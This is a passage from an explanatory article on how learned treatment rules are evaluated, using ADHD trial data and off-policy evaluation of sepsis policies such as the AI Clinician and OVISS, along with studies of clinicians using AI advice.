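
They then applied Q-learning to 138 children from the ADHD trial, 81 of whom had gone through the second randomization. The outcome was classroom performance on a scale from 1 to 5. For non-responders whose families had not followed the first treatment closely, adding the other treatment worked better than intensifying the first by roughly 1.3 to 1.6 points. For those whose families had followed it closely, the results did not clearly favor either option. As a first treatment, behavior therapy seemed better by about 0.3 points for children who had not taken medication the year before, but the 90% confidence interval just included zero.

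These findings better support running another trial than adopting a treatment rule. Dividing 81 children by first treatment, adherence and second treatment leaves about ten in each group. Children on medication were also classed as having low adherence if they missed even one day. When Pelham and colleagues compared all the children who did not respond to medication, whatever their adherence, those who got a higher dose did slightly better on every measure than those who got added behavior therapy. The two analyses used different outcomes, so both could be right, but a doctor's advice to a family that often forgets the tablets depends on which analysis the doctor trusts.

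### Ties and flattering estimates

Q-learning scores each first treatment by the results of the second step that looked best after it, so it is subject to the winner's curse described in the first section. If two second steps are equally good, the chance results that make one look better also inflate the first treatment's score. If the first treatments are also equally good, the one followed by noisier results will tend to have its score inflated more, and Q-learning may choose it for that reason.

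The error nearly disappears when one option is far better than the other, because chance then hardly ever changes which one comes out ahead. An analyst who doesn't know whether the options are tied therefore doesn't know how large the error is. Taking the higher of two nearly equal estimates also makes the usual margins of error unreliable, because they assume that estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve, and this choice produces a lopsided distribution. According to Nahum-Shani and colleagues, even the bootstrap, which gauges uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can fail here. They used a modified version that shrinks a small estimated difference partly or fully to zero before the analysis moves on to the first decision. In simulations they cite, this restored the intended level of confidence.

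More data does not necessarily fix the problem of choosing and evaluating on the same people. *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai, 2026) presents simulations in which an algorithm ranks people by how much they seem to benefit from a treatment, and an analyst then picks the top group, of any size, with the highest estimated benefit. Ordinary confidence limits for the chosen group were correct 84–87% of the time with 100 people, but only 70–72% with 2,500. One explanation is that a larger sample offers more groups to choose from. Limits designed to hold for every possible group at once were correct about 95% of the time, as intended.

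This protection requires making a much weaker claim. Imai applies the method to a trial of estrogen in 252 men with late-stage prostate cancer, where the drug made almost no difference on average. One algorithm selected 19% of the men and estimated that their survival would rise by 27 months, but the lower confidence limit was 4.5 months. A second algorithm selected 32% of the men and a third selected 91%, so a doctor would still have to decide which algorithm to follow.

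### Testing a learned rule on other people

Sample splitting, described in the first section, removes the bias that comes from learning and evaluating a rule on the same people, but it leaves little data for testing in a trial as small as the ADHD study. If researchers set aside a fifth of the 146 children, they would have 29 for the test, and only about ten of those would have followed any particular regime.

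Cross-fitting makes better use of the data. The researchers divide the participants into, say, five equal parts. They learn a rule from four parts, evaluate it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. Then they average the five results. This lets them use every participant for evaluation without testing any rule on the participants it was learned from.

Because the five rules will usually differ, the average estimates how well the learning algorithm performs when it learns from that many people, not how well any one rule performs. If a hospital then runs the algorithm on all the data and adopts the resulting rule, it has evidence about the algorithm, but the rule itself could be better or worse than average.

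### Does the rule pick the right people?

Li and Imai (2024), in *Neyman meets causal machine learning*, show how to evaluate an individualized rule with data from an ordinary randomized trial of a treatment. The rule looks at each person's characteristics and recommends treatment or no treatment. If n₁ participants received the treatment and n₀ did not, the estimated value of the rule is

(total outcome of treated people the rule would treat) / n₁ + (total outcome of untreated people the rule would not treat) / n₀

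This is inverse probability weighting for a single decision. When half of the participants receive the treatment, each person whose assignment matches the rule gets a weight of 2. The rule can come from a neural network or a doctor's hunch, because the calculation uses only the rule's recommendations and people's actual outcomes. It therefore avoids the problem that Bastani and colleagues found in evaluations that rely on a model to fill in missing outcomes. It assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the rule.

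A high value does not show that the tailoring works. If a treatment helps most people, a rule that treats 90% of them will do well even if it chooses them badly. Li and Imai therefore compare the rule with one that treats the same share of people, p, chosen at random:

benefit of targeting = value of the rule − [p × average outcome if everyone is treated + (1 − p) × average outcome if nobody is]

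The result is positive if the people the rule selects benefit more than the people it leaves out. A rule with a higher value can still be worse at selecting whom to treat. Suppose treating everyone raises the average outcome by 10 points. A rule that treats 90% of people and gains 8 points does worse than treating the same share at random, which would gain 9. A rule that treats 10% and gains 2 points does better than random selection, which would gain 1. If there is enough money to treat nearly everyone, the first rule is still the better policy.

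Imai applies this measure to an experiment that randomly assigned kindergarten children to small or regular classes. Among the 1,911 children in the sample, small classes raised math scores by 5.8 points on average. One algorithm, evaluated by cross-fitting, recommended small classes for 79% of the children, and the benefit of targeting was 2.3 points (standard error 0.8). Placing a random 79% in small classes would have gained about 4.6 points, so the rule gained about 6.9 in total, only about 1 point more than placing every child in a small class. Across three algorithms and three school subjects, the benefit of targeting was statistically significant in two of nine cases.

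An alternative is a new trial that randomizes people either to follow the rule or to receive treatment at random. Li and Imai find that this can be less precise than evaluating the rule with an ordinary trial of the same size. In their simulation with 500 people and equal groups, the standard error was more than twice as large. An ordinary trial can also evaluate any number of rules, including ones invented after it ends. But its participants receive a treatment rather than a recommendation, so only a trial of the advice can show whether patients ignore an AI system's advice or respond differently because they believe a treatment was chosen for them.

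The ADHD trial cannot show whether adapting treatment to each child's response helped. About two thirds of the children who began with behavior therapy needed more help at school, so a fair comparison would add medication for a random two thirds of that group. The researchers never added medication for children who were doing well, so nobody knows how they would have fared on it. All four regimes adapt to the child's response, and the trial compares them only with each other. Some other SMARTs include a fixed plan. *Adaptive Intervention for School-Age, Minimally Verbal Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes one with eight regimes, two of which keep every child on the first therapy regardless of progress.

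### Rules that change before the trial ends

All these methods need a rule that researchers can apply to each participant to find out what it would have recommended. The rule can be very complicated and can recommend something different for every child. A program with fixed code and settings qualifies, however many measurements it uses.

Long sequences of decisions are already hard to test, because each choice between two treatments, if made by a fair coin flip, halves the share of participants who match a given regime. After ten such choices, about one participant in a thousand still matches.

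An AI system that rewrites its rule every day, or learns a separate one for each user, poses a more basic problem because there is no fixed rule to test. For health apps that keep adapting during a trial, *Trials of Intervention Principles* suggests randomizing more participants to whatever has worked best so far, if necessary separately for different kinds of patients. This may benefit the participants, but it makes the usual statistical tests harder to interpret.

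Researchers can freeze one version and test it, and the result will hold until the developers change that version. They can also test the whole updating system, as the Fitbit researchers did, but that doesn't validate each new rule the system produces, which may be based on data from different users or on a chance pattern in recent data.

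## Sepsis: judging a treatment policy from old hospital records

Unlike the trials in the previous section, hospital records contain treatments that doctors chose for their own reasons. An evaluator can still use these records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed a computer's advice. This is off-policy evaluation applied to a series of decisions.

Researchers have often tried to judge treatment policies for sepsis from old hospital records. In sepsis, an infection leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Many patients' blood pressure falls, and doctors respond with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors disagree about how much to give and when. It would be unethical to let an untested program try out treatments on these patients, but hospitals have records of tens of thousands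 of past patients.

### What the AI Clinician learned

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt. The researchers used 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, from the public database MIMIC-III, and divided up to three days of each patient's data into four-hour steps. An algorithm assigned each step to one of 750 clusters, called states, based on the patient's measurements. The researchers divided the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which made 25 possible actions.

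The program counted how often patients moved from each state to every other state after each action. It used these counts to calculate which action in each state should give patients the best chance of surviving 90 days, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100. The researchers built 500 versions from different random selections of the data and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit among Boston patients left out of its training data.

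The best of 500 versions can score well partly by luck (the winner's curse), so they tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, with survival to discharge as the outcome. In this test, the doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations.

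The estimate looks less plausible when translated into deaths. If a share m of patients die, the value is roughly 100 × (1 − 2m), ignoring a small discount for later outcomes. A value of 84.5 therefore implies that about 8% of patients would die, about half the 16.4% who did die. Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that every attempt in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop a treatment that reduces sepsis deaths had failed. Better dosing of existing drugs might still save many lives, but halving mortality would be extraordinary.

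### Weighting the patients who happened to match

The evaluator starts by estimating the behavior policy, which is how often doctors chose each action in each state. At every step, the evaluator divides the probability that the new policy would choose the doctor's action by the probability that doctors would choose it. Multiplying these ratios gives the patient's importance weight:

w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_doctors(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_doctors(a_T | s_T)]

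Here s is the patient's state, a is the action the doctor took, and T is the number of steps. If the new policy recommends only one action in each state, each numerator is 1 when the doctor took that action and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement gives the whole record a weight of zero. This is the same inverse probability weighting as in the ADHD trial, except that the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities.

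In an invented example with 20 patients and two decisions each, three patients happened to get what the policy recommends both times:

| Patient | Probability that doctors follow the policy at step 1 | At step 2 | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 | survived |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | died |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | survived |
| 17 others | | | 0 | not used |

Basic importance sampling adds up the survivors' weights and divides by the number of patients, which gives a survival rate of (8 + 4) / 20 = 60%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead, which gives 12 / 16 = 75%.

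The basic estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one dataset. If two more of the 20 patients had matched with a weight of 8 and survived, the basic estimate would be 28 / 20 = 140%. The weighted estimate stays between 0% and 100%, but it is biased in small samples. If patient A were the only match, it would be 100% survival. Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted estimate.

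The longer a patient's stay, the less likely the record is to match the policy throughout. If doctors match a fixed policy with probability 0.7 at each step, about 1% of records match over 13 steps, or 52 hours (0.7¹³), compared with 24% over four steps. The four-step stays are therefore about 25 times as likely to match. The weights are meant to compensate, with a 13-step match getting a weight of 103 and a four-step match getting 4.2. But a small dataset may contain no long stays that match, or only one that dominates the result.

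Per-decision methods weight each outcome only by the decisions that came before it. This doesn't help when the only outcome is survival at the end of the stay, but it does when there are outcomes throughout. *EHR-MPC* (2026), for example, scores every change in a patient's organ failure and caps each step's ratio at 10. A cap makes the estimate more stable but biases it, because the weights no longer fully correct for the difference between the two policies.

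### Using a model to fill the gaps

An evaluator can also build a statistical model of how patients respond to treatment and simulate the new policy in it, instead of weighting records. The estimate varies less than a weighted one because every record contributes to the model. But a policy can look best only because of the model's errors, as in the simulated refugee assignments in the first section. These errors are likely to be largest for treatments that doctors rarely gave. Fitted Q evaluation, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of a given policy, carries a similar risk.

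Doubly robust methods combine a model with weights. For a single decision,

estimate = average of [predicted outcome under the policy + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome for the action taken)]

The part after the plus sign uses matching patients to correct the model's errors. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the estimated behavior policy is right. Suppose a model predicts 90% survival for everyone, but the weighted survival rate among matching patients is 75%. A weighted version of the formula would lower the estimate by 15 points. If no patients match, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 90%.

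### What the records have to contain

These methods need coverage, meaning that the records contain each recommended action in the situations where the policy recommends it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that, without it, algorithms tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the algorithms estimated better outcomes for minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried.

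The developers of the AI Clinician reduced this risk by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That may be enough data to study one decision, but not a series of them. If doctors follow each recommendation 5% of the time, only one patient in 8,000 will receive the recommended treatment three times in a row.

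The records must also include everything that could cause confounding. If a doctor withholds a drug because a patient looks better than her test results suggest, and the patient survives, an evaluator who sees only the test results may conclude that withholding the drug helped. No statistical test can prove that no such information is missing, so Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to ask clinicians what the records might leave out.

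Finally, the states have to describe patients well enough. If they use only current measurements, a patient whose blood pressure is falling can end up in the same state as one whose pressure is recovering. To see how much the choice of states matters, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new recommendations agreed with the original ones only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

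Some of the conflicting recommendations may be about equally good, in which case the disagreement would cause few deaths. But a doctor could not treat any of them as the best dose for a particular patient, because the recommendation might change when the researchers rerun the clustering.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician were among Gottesman's co-authors. The team learned policies from MIMIC-III in much the same way, with 750 states and 25 actions, and tested them on patients they had set aside. They repeated this with 50 random divisions of the data.

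Each test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for all patients. Even if the 25 patients counted equally, the margin of error for a survival rate near 80% would be about 16 percentage points. A policy that always took the doctors' most common action would be the easiest to evaluate, but it matched only 167 patients, who stayed for an average of six steps.

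The estimators gave different values for the learned policy. Survival again scored +100 and death −100, but outcomes lost 5% of their value with each step, so the doctors' 21% mortality corresponded to a value of about 30. The basic estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The model-based estimates went as high as 70. If stays were unchanged, a value of 50 would mean that no one died, so 70 would require both no deaths and stays about half as long.

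A weighted doubly robust estimator showed an advantage for the learned policy, though Gottesman and colleagues warn that it retains some of the model's optimistic bias. Under a weighted per-decision estimator that used no model, the advantage disappeared and a policy of never treating anyone scored best. Only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors match that policy, and they were less ill to begin with. The weights can correct for this difference only to the extent that the states capture how ill each patient was.

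Gottesman and colleagues also plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended. For the learned policy, the plots were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses matched. Komorowski and colleagues had cited a similar pattern in support of the AI Clinician. But the plots were also U-shaped for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plots. So for all three policies, the patients who received far more than the recommended dose were mostly the sickest ones.

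### How many patients really count

Gottesman and colleagues call the 25 patients their "effective sample size", but they simply counted non-zero weights. The usual formula also takes into account how unequal the weights are:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9, because that one patient accounts for about half of the total weight.

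The difference matters for the AI Clinician. Its developers assumed in the evaluation that it would take its recommended action 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. This gives every patient a non-zero weight, so a simple count would include them all. But a single disagreement makes a patient's weight roughly 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. The formula would therefore show if only a few patients determined the result, which could still happen.

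### The dispute over the AI Clinician

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out a warning sign in the original results, where giving no drugs at all had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 versions. It also argues that the evaluation hardly graded the AI on difficult cases. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but has almost no influence on the AI's score if the AI would have chosen differently.

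Jeter and colleagues then built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. They estimated that the best policy would cut mortality from 40% to about 30%. But when one patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours, the program advised no treatment. Jeter and colleagues thought it hadn't learned how the drugs affect blood pressure because it was scored only on survival.

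They also criticized the four-hour steps. Within a single step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a dose of vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor dose, so a program could learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for giving no drugs is misleading because it uses only the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, so the good outcomes of untreated patients could not explain the policy's high estimated value. They also objected that Jeter's team had used different patients and a different model, and singled out one unusual case. That patient's doctors had themselves tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, perhaps for a reason not recorded in the data.

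On the scoring, they cited evidence that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival. They accepted that four-hour steps are coarse and wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They also acknowledged a flaw in their mortality plots, which averaged the differences between each patient's actual and recommended doses over time. A patient who got a liter more fluid than recommended and later a liter less would count as having followed the advice.

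The reply answers the charge that the AI Clinician scored well simply by withholding drugs. The broader objection remains, and Komorowski and colleagues agree that little can be inferred where two policies differ. Their patient model predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy, almost exactly the actual 22.5%, but this doesn't test its predictions for treatments the doctors seldom chose.

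Jeter and colleagues go too far in saying that the evaluation ignores the deaths of difficult patients. Some of those patients received the treatment the AI would have recommended, and their large weights are meant to make them represent those who did not. This can work if there are enough of them and the records show how ill they were. Gottesman's results suggest that there were too few.

### Checks on the evidence, and shorter time steps

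Later research confirmed that the results depend heavily on researchers' choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* found that recommendations for sepsis patients could change significantly with the measurements used, the length of the time steps, the scoring of outcomes, and even the random numbers used to start training. *Position* (2024), which covers more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, found that random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on how researchers scored outcomes and estimated values.

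Shorter time steps would address one of Jeter's criticisms, but they make evaluation harder because each extra decision is another chance for the doctor and the policy to disagree. A 52-hour stay has 13 four-hour steps or 52 one-hour steps. For 1% of such records to match the policy throughout, doctors would have to agree with it about 70% of the time at each four-hour step, or 91% at each one-hour step. Doctors often leave a dose unchanged from one hour to the next, which makes the higher rate easier to reach.

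Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours in 18,377 intensive care stays. They paired the measurements from each step with the treatment in the next, so that a drug's effect on blood pressure would not appear to be the reason for giving it. Survivors scored 100 and patients who died scored 0, so the doctors' average was 94.09.

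Estimated values were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small, and fell as it grew. A researcher who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one with little evidence behind it. To prevent this, Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size, though they had to choose the cutoffs by hand. They conclude that policies learned with one- and two-hour steps performed best overall. But the advantage over doctors is uncertain. In 15 of the 16 results they report for the method they found more stable, the confidence interval for the policy's value includes the doctors' 94.09.

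Low effective sample sizes also occur outside sepsis. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates a policy for choosing drugs to prevent blood clots in stroke patients. Its effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or about 0.2%, below a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The largest weight was close to a quadrillion. The paper attributes the policy's apparent gains to confounding, which would bias the estimate even if every patient counted equally.

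An evaluator can check for some kinds of bias without using the outcomes. If the weights work properly, patients whose treatment matched the policy should, after weighting, resemble the whole group in age, blood pressure and other recorded characteristics. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) applies this check to sepsis data and finds that balance is achievable only for the first two time steps. Capping the weights or dividing them by their total are the usual ways to stabilize an estimate, but the paper warns that either can make the groups appear balanced when they are not, so an evaluator should run the check on the original weights.

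Researchers can also test an estimator on simulated patients, because they can run the policy in the simulator and learn its true value there. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) does this with a simulator based on MIMIC-III, and notes that it does not test whether any treatment works. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients whose condition changes continuously, so researchers can compare fixed decision times with flexible ones. Such tests can expose a bad estimator, but a policy that does well in a simulator may still fail with real patients.

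### Staying close to what doctors do

Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that resemble doctors' decisions, because more records will match those policies. They also suggest letting a policy offer several acceptable treatments instead of one. This limits how much a policy can improve on current practice, but makes it easier to tell whether it does.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a large language model. The researchers trained the model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The model proposes several candidates, and a separate program, trained on patient outcomes, picks one. Importance weights require probabilities that ordinary written advice doesn't provide, so the researchers designed the system so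 they could calculate the exact probability of each action.

Among MIMIC-III patients not used to train the system, its value by a doubly robust estimate was 0.214 higher than the doctors' on the study's own scale, with a confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q evaluation also favored the system. This agreement is only modestly reassuring, because both methods rely on the same records and would share any bias from missing information. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the records may not cover every action the system selects, even though it starts from doctor-like proposals. The MIMIC-III admissions date from 2001 to 2012, so the comparison is with how doctors at one hospital treated sepsis well over a decade ago.

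### A narrower question: when to add vasopressin

A policy that makes fewer kinds of decisions is also easier to evaluate. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) describes OVISS, a study of patients with septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Doctors often add a second one, vasopressin, but there is little evidence about when to start it. The study's program decides each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

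The researchers derived the rule from data on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

In the outside hospitals, doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, while the rule recommended it for 87%. The rule also recommended starting vasopressin earlier, at a lower dose of norepinephrine. The rule's average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a confidence interval from 15 to 52. Among the 628 California patients, the estimated advantage was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

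In another analysis, patients whose doctors' decisions agreed with the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in the hospital than other patients, after adjustment for recorded differences between them (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This analysis resembles the mortality plots that Gottesman and colleagues criticized, but it adjusts for how ill patients were.

OVISS addresses several objections to the AI Clinician. It uses one-hour steps, and its reward includes short-term measures such as blood pressure. All of its patients were already on a vasopressor, so untreated, healthier patients could not make the rule look good. The researchers also tested three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds a fixed level, and found that they were associated with higher mortality. The method therefore does not make every rule look good, although the simple rules may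 have looked bad partly because they start treatment in sicker patients.

Coverage is still a concern because the rule recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. At least 56% of patients therefore never received a drug that the rule would have given them. When the rule and the doctors both chose vasopressin, doctors started it in the hour the rule recommended for only 14% of patients. The main article gives no effective sample size, so readers cannot tell how many patients the 31-point advantage depends on.

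To assess confounding, the researchers calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away the link with mortality. It would have to raise both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by more than 45%. Effects that large are not unusual in intensive care. The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, and either could strongly affect survival. The researchers also looked for associations that should not exist, such as a link between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered hour. They found none that was statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise.

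The results also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. They were no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weight on each part of the reward. This doesn't show whether the benefit was real, because a less suitable analysis could make either a real or a false benefit disappear. Subgroup results from an earlier randomized trial also suggested that vasopressin may help patients with less severe shock, though the evidence was weak.

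Kalimouttou and colleagues say that the rule needs randomized trials before doctors use it at the bedside. About 41% of the patients in the outside hospitals died. If following the rule really lowered the odds of death by 19%, mortality would fall to about 36%, and a trial would need roughly 1,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if doctors in the comparison group often started vasopressin early anyway, or if doctors who received the rule's advice often ignored it. OVISS used the records of more than 14,000 patients, but a much smaller trial could give a more trustworthy answer because chance would decide whose doctors received the advice.

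## Sepsis at the bedside: what clinicians can check

Developers of sepsis programs mostly intend them to advise a doctor, who then decides what to give. An experienced doctor's review of every dose could make up for the lack of evidence that the program's policy saves lives, but only if doctors can tell good advice from bad.

### Doctor and program as one policy

When doctors can accept, change, delay or ignore advice, their patients get neither the program's policy nor the doctors' usual one. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls the result a joint human–AI policy. In symbols,

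treatment = h(x, z, r)

Here x is the patient's record, r is the program's recommendation, and z is whatever the doctor knows that the record lacks, such as how the patient looks. The function h describes how the doctor combines them, which may depend on workload, trust in the program and how the screen presents the advice. The estimates in the previous section are for policies that nearly always give r, so they are weak evidence of the joint policy's value.

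Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023) reports a trial that found no difference in the rate of clots between the study group and the control group. But doctors in the study group followed the program's advice to start blood thinners in high-risk patients only 25.8% of the time. The trial showed that giving doctors the advice didn't help, but not whether the advice would have helped if they had followed it. If advice helps only when doctors follow it, following it a quarter of the time cuts the average benefit to about a quarter, and a trial needs about 15 times as many patients to detect that benefit as it would if doctors always followed the advice (1 / 0.258²).

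### Six hard cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a sepsis program first on its own and then when doctors used it. The program finds the 100 moments in past patients' records most similar to the current patient's situation, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. It chooses among 12 combinations of vasopressors and fluid management for the next four hours.

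The researchers first applied weighted importance sampling to 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The program's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), on a scale where survival counted +15 and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. If the whole gain came from survival, there would be roughly 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients. A gain that large is hard to believe, because the program agreed with the doctors on 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions.

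The advantage disappeared in complex cases. The program scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors among patients for whom the plausible treatments varied widely, and 2.98 points lower among those with abnormal values in many organ systems. Both intervals include zero, so the program may have been no worse than the doctors in these cases, but its score relative to theirs was significantly lower than in simpler cases.

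The experiment therefore used six complex cases, written up from real patients. In late 2025, 228 US critical care physicians each decided on treatment for four to six of them, choosing from 14 to 16 options. Each physician saw one type of advice, which the researchers withheld for one randomly chosen case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every option from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the program's output. The measure of success was how often physicians picked a top-rated option:

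| Advice | Physicians' actual choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also did better than unaided physicians, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The only significant difference was between physicians who saw a single recommendation and those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002). Sivaraman and colleagues had originally registered a different main analysis, using the full seven-point ratings. On that measure, the same difference was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the gain over unaided physicians was smaller.

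### How poor advice could lead to better decisions

Physicians rarely followed the recommendation exactly. The share who chose the recommended plan rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it, and it rose about as much for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, physicians also tended to move to a plan one step away, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressor. These neighboring plans were top-rated much more often than plans further away. HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* reports similar behavior in an earlier study, in which most of 24 clinicians "negotiated" with a program, accepting parts of its advice.

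Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a surprising recommendation makes physicians reconsider the case. One participant wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." If so, a message asking physicians to think again might help as much as the program, but the experiment had no group that received such a message. The researchers added the analysis of neighboring plans after collecting the data. It divides only six cases into those with good and poor advice, so a different set of cases could produce a different result.

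### Doses move, and explanations don't seem to matter

The developers of the AI Clinician had already tested how its advice affects prescribing. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues showed 86 intensive care doctors 16 patient cases each. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, what their peers had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

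Compared with no advice, the AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour, or 85 mL an hour when it came with an explanation. Peers' prescriptions shifted doses by 70 mL an hour, but that shift was not statistically significant. How useful doctors found the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. These results do not show whether the new doses were better, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

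A more realistic experiment put doctors in a simulated intensive care ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Nineteen of the doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). They looked at the AI screen more when its advice was dangerous (962 fixations on average, against 704), but they did not clearly look more at the explanations, which are supposed to help doctors spot bad advice. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

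### Errors a reviewer can see

The same simulation measured how often doctors catch dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 doctors six scenarios each. The researchers invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe by setting a dose far too high or far too low. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92%. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

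At these rates, most of the recommendations doctors stop would be safe in a hospital where dangerous advice is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 recommendations are unsafe. Doctors would stop 83 of those and let 17 through, but they would also stop about 2,870 safe ones, so only one in 36 stopped recommendations would be dangerous. Doctors in practice might also be less alert than the participants, who had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients.

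Software can catch some of these errors before a doctor sees them. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Of 984,269 time points, doctors' recorded decisions were hazardous by these definitions at 21,489, and the AI Clinician's recommendations were at 20,079. After the researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for such decisions, its count fell to 18,929.

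That is still a lot of apparently dangerous advice. A penalty lowers an action's score, but the program will still choose it if the expected benefit is large enough. Zhao therefore argues that developers shouldn't rely on penalties alone to rule out unacceptable actions. A fixed rule that blocks them would bring the count to zero. But some of these decisions may have been reasonable, since doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A doctor would therefore need a way to override the rule.

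Missing data are another problem clinicians can see. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, examined whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments, where sepsis treatment often starts. Fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, according to *Beyond Prediction* (2025). A program can display a warning when it has estimated a missing value. A doctor can also spot an impossible state, such as a recorded blood pressure of zero in a patient who is talking.

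### Errors nobody can see in one patient

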